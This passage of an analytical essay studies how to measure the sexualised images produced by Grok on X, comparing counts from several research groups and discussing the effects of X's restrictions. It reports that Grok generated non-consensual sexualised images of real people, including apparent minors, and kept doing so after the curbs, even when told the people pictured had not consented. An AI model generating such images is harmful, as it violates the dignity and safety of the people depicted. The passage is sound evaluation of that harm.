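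The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. It classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised and estimated that the full set contained about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour.

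| Source | Window | What it counted | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 22–30 December | All images | 35,000 |
| *New York Times* | 31 December–8 January | All images | 490,000 |
| *New York Times* | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 273,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 161,000 |

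The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. CCDH's 11 days include two from before Musk's posts, which lower its daily average, and Oh's figure covers a single day.

Definitions matter more, because the *Times* counted only women, while CCDH counted men, women and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. If women also made up 81% in CCDH's sample, its share for women alone would be about 53%. That is still well above the *Times*'s 41%, probably because the *Times* aimed for a conservative estimate.

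Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. With 20,000 images, the 95% margin on CCDH's 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images on an estimate of 3 million. Sampling error matters much more for the sexualised images of children, because the sample contained only 101. CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 has a 95% interval from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, which treats this central estimate as a minimum. The interval also doesn't account for classification errors, such as images of children that CCDH's software failed to recognise.

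None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the people pictured had consented, and Indicator saw many adult performers asking Grok to alter their own pictures for attention. Indicator also reports Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which understates it by a factor of 24.

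### The feature or the publicity

The timing of the surge matches Musk's posts better than the launch. Grok averaged 35,000 images a day over the nine days before the posts, even though one-click editing was available for some of that time. It averaged 490,000 a day over the next nine. An analyst who used the launch as the only interruption date would attribute the effect of the publicity to the feature itself.

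Some evidence suggests that requests were growing before Musk posted. The Quint found more of them from 27 December and hundreds by 30 December. The published totals also suggest an earlier rise. CCDH estimated 4.6 million images over 11 days, and the *Times* counted 4.4 million over the last nine, which leaves about 200,000 for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. That would leave about 16,000 a day for the week before, so output would have grown sixfold by the time of the posts. But the 200,000 is a small difference between two large totals from different organisations, and a 5% error in either could account for all of it. Daily counts for the last week of December would show whether output rose before the posts.

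If requests were already multiplying by word of mouth, they might have taken off later even without Musk. New Year's Eve may also have increased requests, since many people were on holiday. X's head of product announced record engagement over four days in early January, when social media was also filling with fakes after the capture of Venezuela's president. Higher traffic can explain only a little of the increase, though, because traffic on X surely did not grow fourteenfold.

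An analyst could estimate how much Musk's posts added to the surge once the feature existed. Hourly counts would suit this well, as would data on whether the people making requests had seen the posts. Even with perfect data, it would not make sense to divide the surge into a part from the feature and a part from the posts, because the posts depended on having the feature to advertise, and the feature might have spread slowly without them. The publicity was also not a single event, as Musk kept promoting Grok. Indicator counted at least 30 of his posts celebrating its users and features on 7 and 8 January.

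If another company adds a similar editing tool but its owner doesn't show it off to a huge audience, the company should not expect the same fourteenfold rise in nine days.

### Why a reversal is stronger evidence

In a reversal design, researchers introduce a change, withdraw it and check whether the outcome returns to its old level, as it nearly did after New Hampshire dropped its limit on prescriptions. A confounder such as FTX's collapse can cause a jump that looks like an effect of the change, but it could also explain the later fall only if it ended around when the change was withdrawn.

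For Grok, an analyst could fit all four dates to daily counts:

log(Y_t) = b0 + b1·T + c1·L_t + c2·M_t + c3·P_t + c4·R_t

Y_t is the number of sexualised images on day t, and T counts days instead of months. L_t, M_t, P_t and R_t change from 0 to 1 at the launch, Musk's posts, the limit to paying users and the technical restrictions, respectively. On a natural-log scale, a fourteenfold rise corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.6. If access drove the surge, c3 and c4 should be negative. If the restrictions removed the whole effect, the four coefficients should add up to about zero.

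The weakness here is that online crazes also end by themselves. In the week of the paid limit, Indicator predicted that this one would probably fade. X also imposed its restrictions when it did because the images had become so numerous, and a series at a record high is likely to fall somewhat anyway (regression to the mean). New Hampshire's case did not have this problem, because chronically ill people's need for prescriptions does not fade like a craze.

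The backlash is another confounder, because it caused the restrictions and may also have discouraged users directly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did the next day. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and California announced one on 14 January. The daily counts would fall in the same way whether users stopped making these images for fear of prosecution or because they no longer could.

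### What happened after each restriction

Conger and colleagues report that the paid limit significantly reduced the number of images. A news report from 9 January, republished as LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), already describes a "noticeable decline" from days earlier. The only number for this period comes second-hand from The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, a short news summary. It attributes to Oh a count of roughly 1,500 harmful images per hour after the limit, about 60% of Grok's public images.

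If that is right, the hourly count fell by 78% from 6,700, and Grok's total output was about 60,000 images a day, an eighth of its average during the surge. If Oh made the second count four days after the first, the hourly count would have had to halve about every two days for a fading craze alone to explain the drop. That is possible but fast, especially while Musk was still promoting Grok. The summary does not date the count or explain the method, so the count is weak evidence.

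AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half between 25 December and 1 January to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. X did not announce its technical restrictions until 14 January. AI Forensics suspects that xAI was installing safeguards before it announced them, but users may instead have been losing interest. An analyst who used 14 January as the interruption date would put most of the fall in the "before" period and could conclude that the restrictions had little effect.

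These figures suggest that the paid limit mainly cut the number of images and that later safeguards changed what the images showed. The sexualised share could also have fallen because the craze faded while people kept requesting other pictures. Conger and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the safeguards worked. After the January announcement, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

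A better analysis would count requests as well as images, since both are public on X. If people kept asking but Grok stopped producing the images, the restriction caused the fall in images. If requests fell first, the backlash or the end of the craze caused it. This is practical, since AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests for its first report.

Paying users could serve as a comparison series between 9 and 14 January, because the first restriction did not change their access, while all users were exposed to the backlash. The analyst should sort accounts by whether they were paying on 1 January, since some people may have subscribed to keep their access. The comparison would underestimate the restriction's effect if non-paying users found workarounds, and Tech Brew (2026) reports that simple ones still let any X user generate images after the limit.

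### Grok's own app and website

The restrictions on X did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. The app was still free on 9 January, and two weeks later people could still use both to make sexual images in private. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that the app and website would produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

Desmarais (2026) reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analyzed in mid-January. The material presumably came from Grok's app or website, since the finding cannot describe its public replies on X, where the share showing people in minimal attire was by then below 10%. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the curbs and found that it still produced sexualized images at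 times, even when they told it that the people pictured did not consent.

These tests show what users could still do, but not how many people moved from X. Some people had already been using Grok privately. Indicator describes Telegram group members who shared tips for making sexual deepfakes with it. One complained that the public craze would ruin it for them.

The result depends heavily on how many users moved from X to Grok's app and website. Suppose Grok's account on X made 100 sexualised images a minute before the restrictions and 20 afterwards, while the app and website went from 20 to 60. The count on X would fall by 80%, but the total would fall by only a third, from 120 to 80. The app would also be a poor comparison series, because it would have gained users from X. Only xAI has the records to calculate the total.

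### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok on X from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's page of replies at random times and record the latest exchanges. Of about 2 million conversations, 51,477 contained an image that Grok had made, and the researchers could retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and one researcher confirmed that in 1,526 of the flagged conversations a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it.

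That is 3.05% of the conversations with images, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. Cases appeared throughout the period, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%. So six weeks later, neither restriction had ended the practice, even in public.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because the model may have missed some cases. Fontana and colleagues believe it missed few, since it found over 98% of the cases in a test on 200 conversations, but half of those conversations were ones it had flagged, compared with 5% of the full set. If it missed one case in every 100 unflagged conversations, it would have missed about 470 in all, and the share would be 4%. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of these were cases, the share would be close to 6%, without counting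 any the model missed.

Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so, as they acknowledge, their 3% cannot be compared with CCDH's 65% to conclude that the restrictions removed 95% of the problem. They counted only explicit requests concerning real people, whereas CCDH counted any image of a person in swimwear. They also capped their collection at about 60,000 conversations a day, so they measured the share of such requests, not the total number. Running the same model and the same human check on a sample of posts from December and January would supply the missing baseline, at least for posts that still exist.

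The 1,526 remaining cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended those nine accounts, the series would have dropped by about 20% with no change to Grok or to anyone else's behaviour. The number of users is therefore worth publishing alongside the number of images.

### One tool's output and the total

All these counts cover only Grok, so they alone cannot show whether the total number of such images rose. Some users may have switched from other tools, as spammers may have done when they began to write with language models. But switching is a poor explanation for the surge in public images, because the surge was so large. On the day Oh counted 6,700 images an hour from Grok, the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, Fortune (2026) reports. TechSpot takes 79 to be the total for all five. Even if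 it was the average for each site, their combined 395 an hour would be 6% of Grok's output, so users switching from those sites could not account for most of Grok's images.

Dedicated apps for undressing people in photographs reach millions of users, according to Indicator, but nobody publishes a daily count of the images made privately with them. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that X's problem with AI-made sexual images extends beyond Grok. The number of public images almost certainly rose in early January, but it is unknown how much the total, including private images, rose or how far it fell after the restrictions.

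The number of images is also an imperfect measure of harm. Ten versions of one picture count ten times, even if they all show one person. An image posted under a woman's own photograph, where her friends and colleagues can see it, may hurt her more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. A weekly count of the different people pictured without consent would be a better measure. So would the number of reports from victims to a helpline that covers every tool, although publicity about Grok would probably have raised that number too.

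The European Union's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first days of December 2026, giving analysts another interruption date. Vergnolle writes that the European Commission's investigation of X is still unresolved. To measure the ban's effect, an analyst would need a daily series that started months before the ban and used one definition throughout. Fontana and colleagues asked X for access to such data in late 2025, under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X refused.
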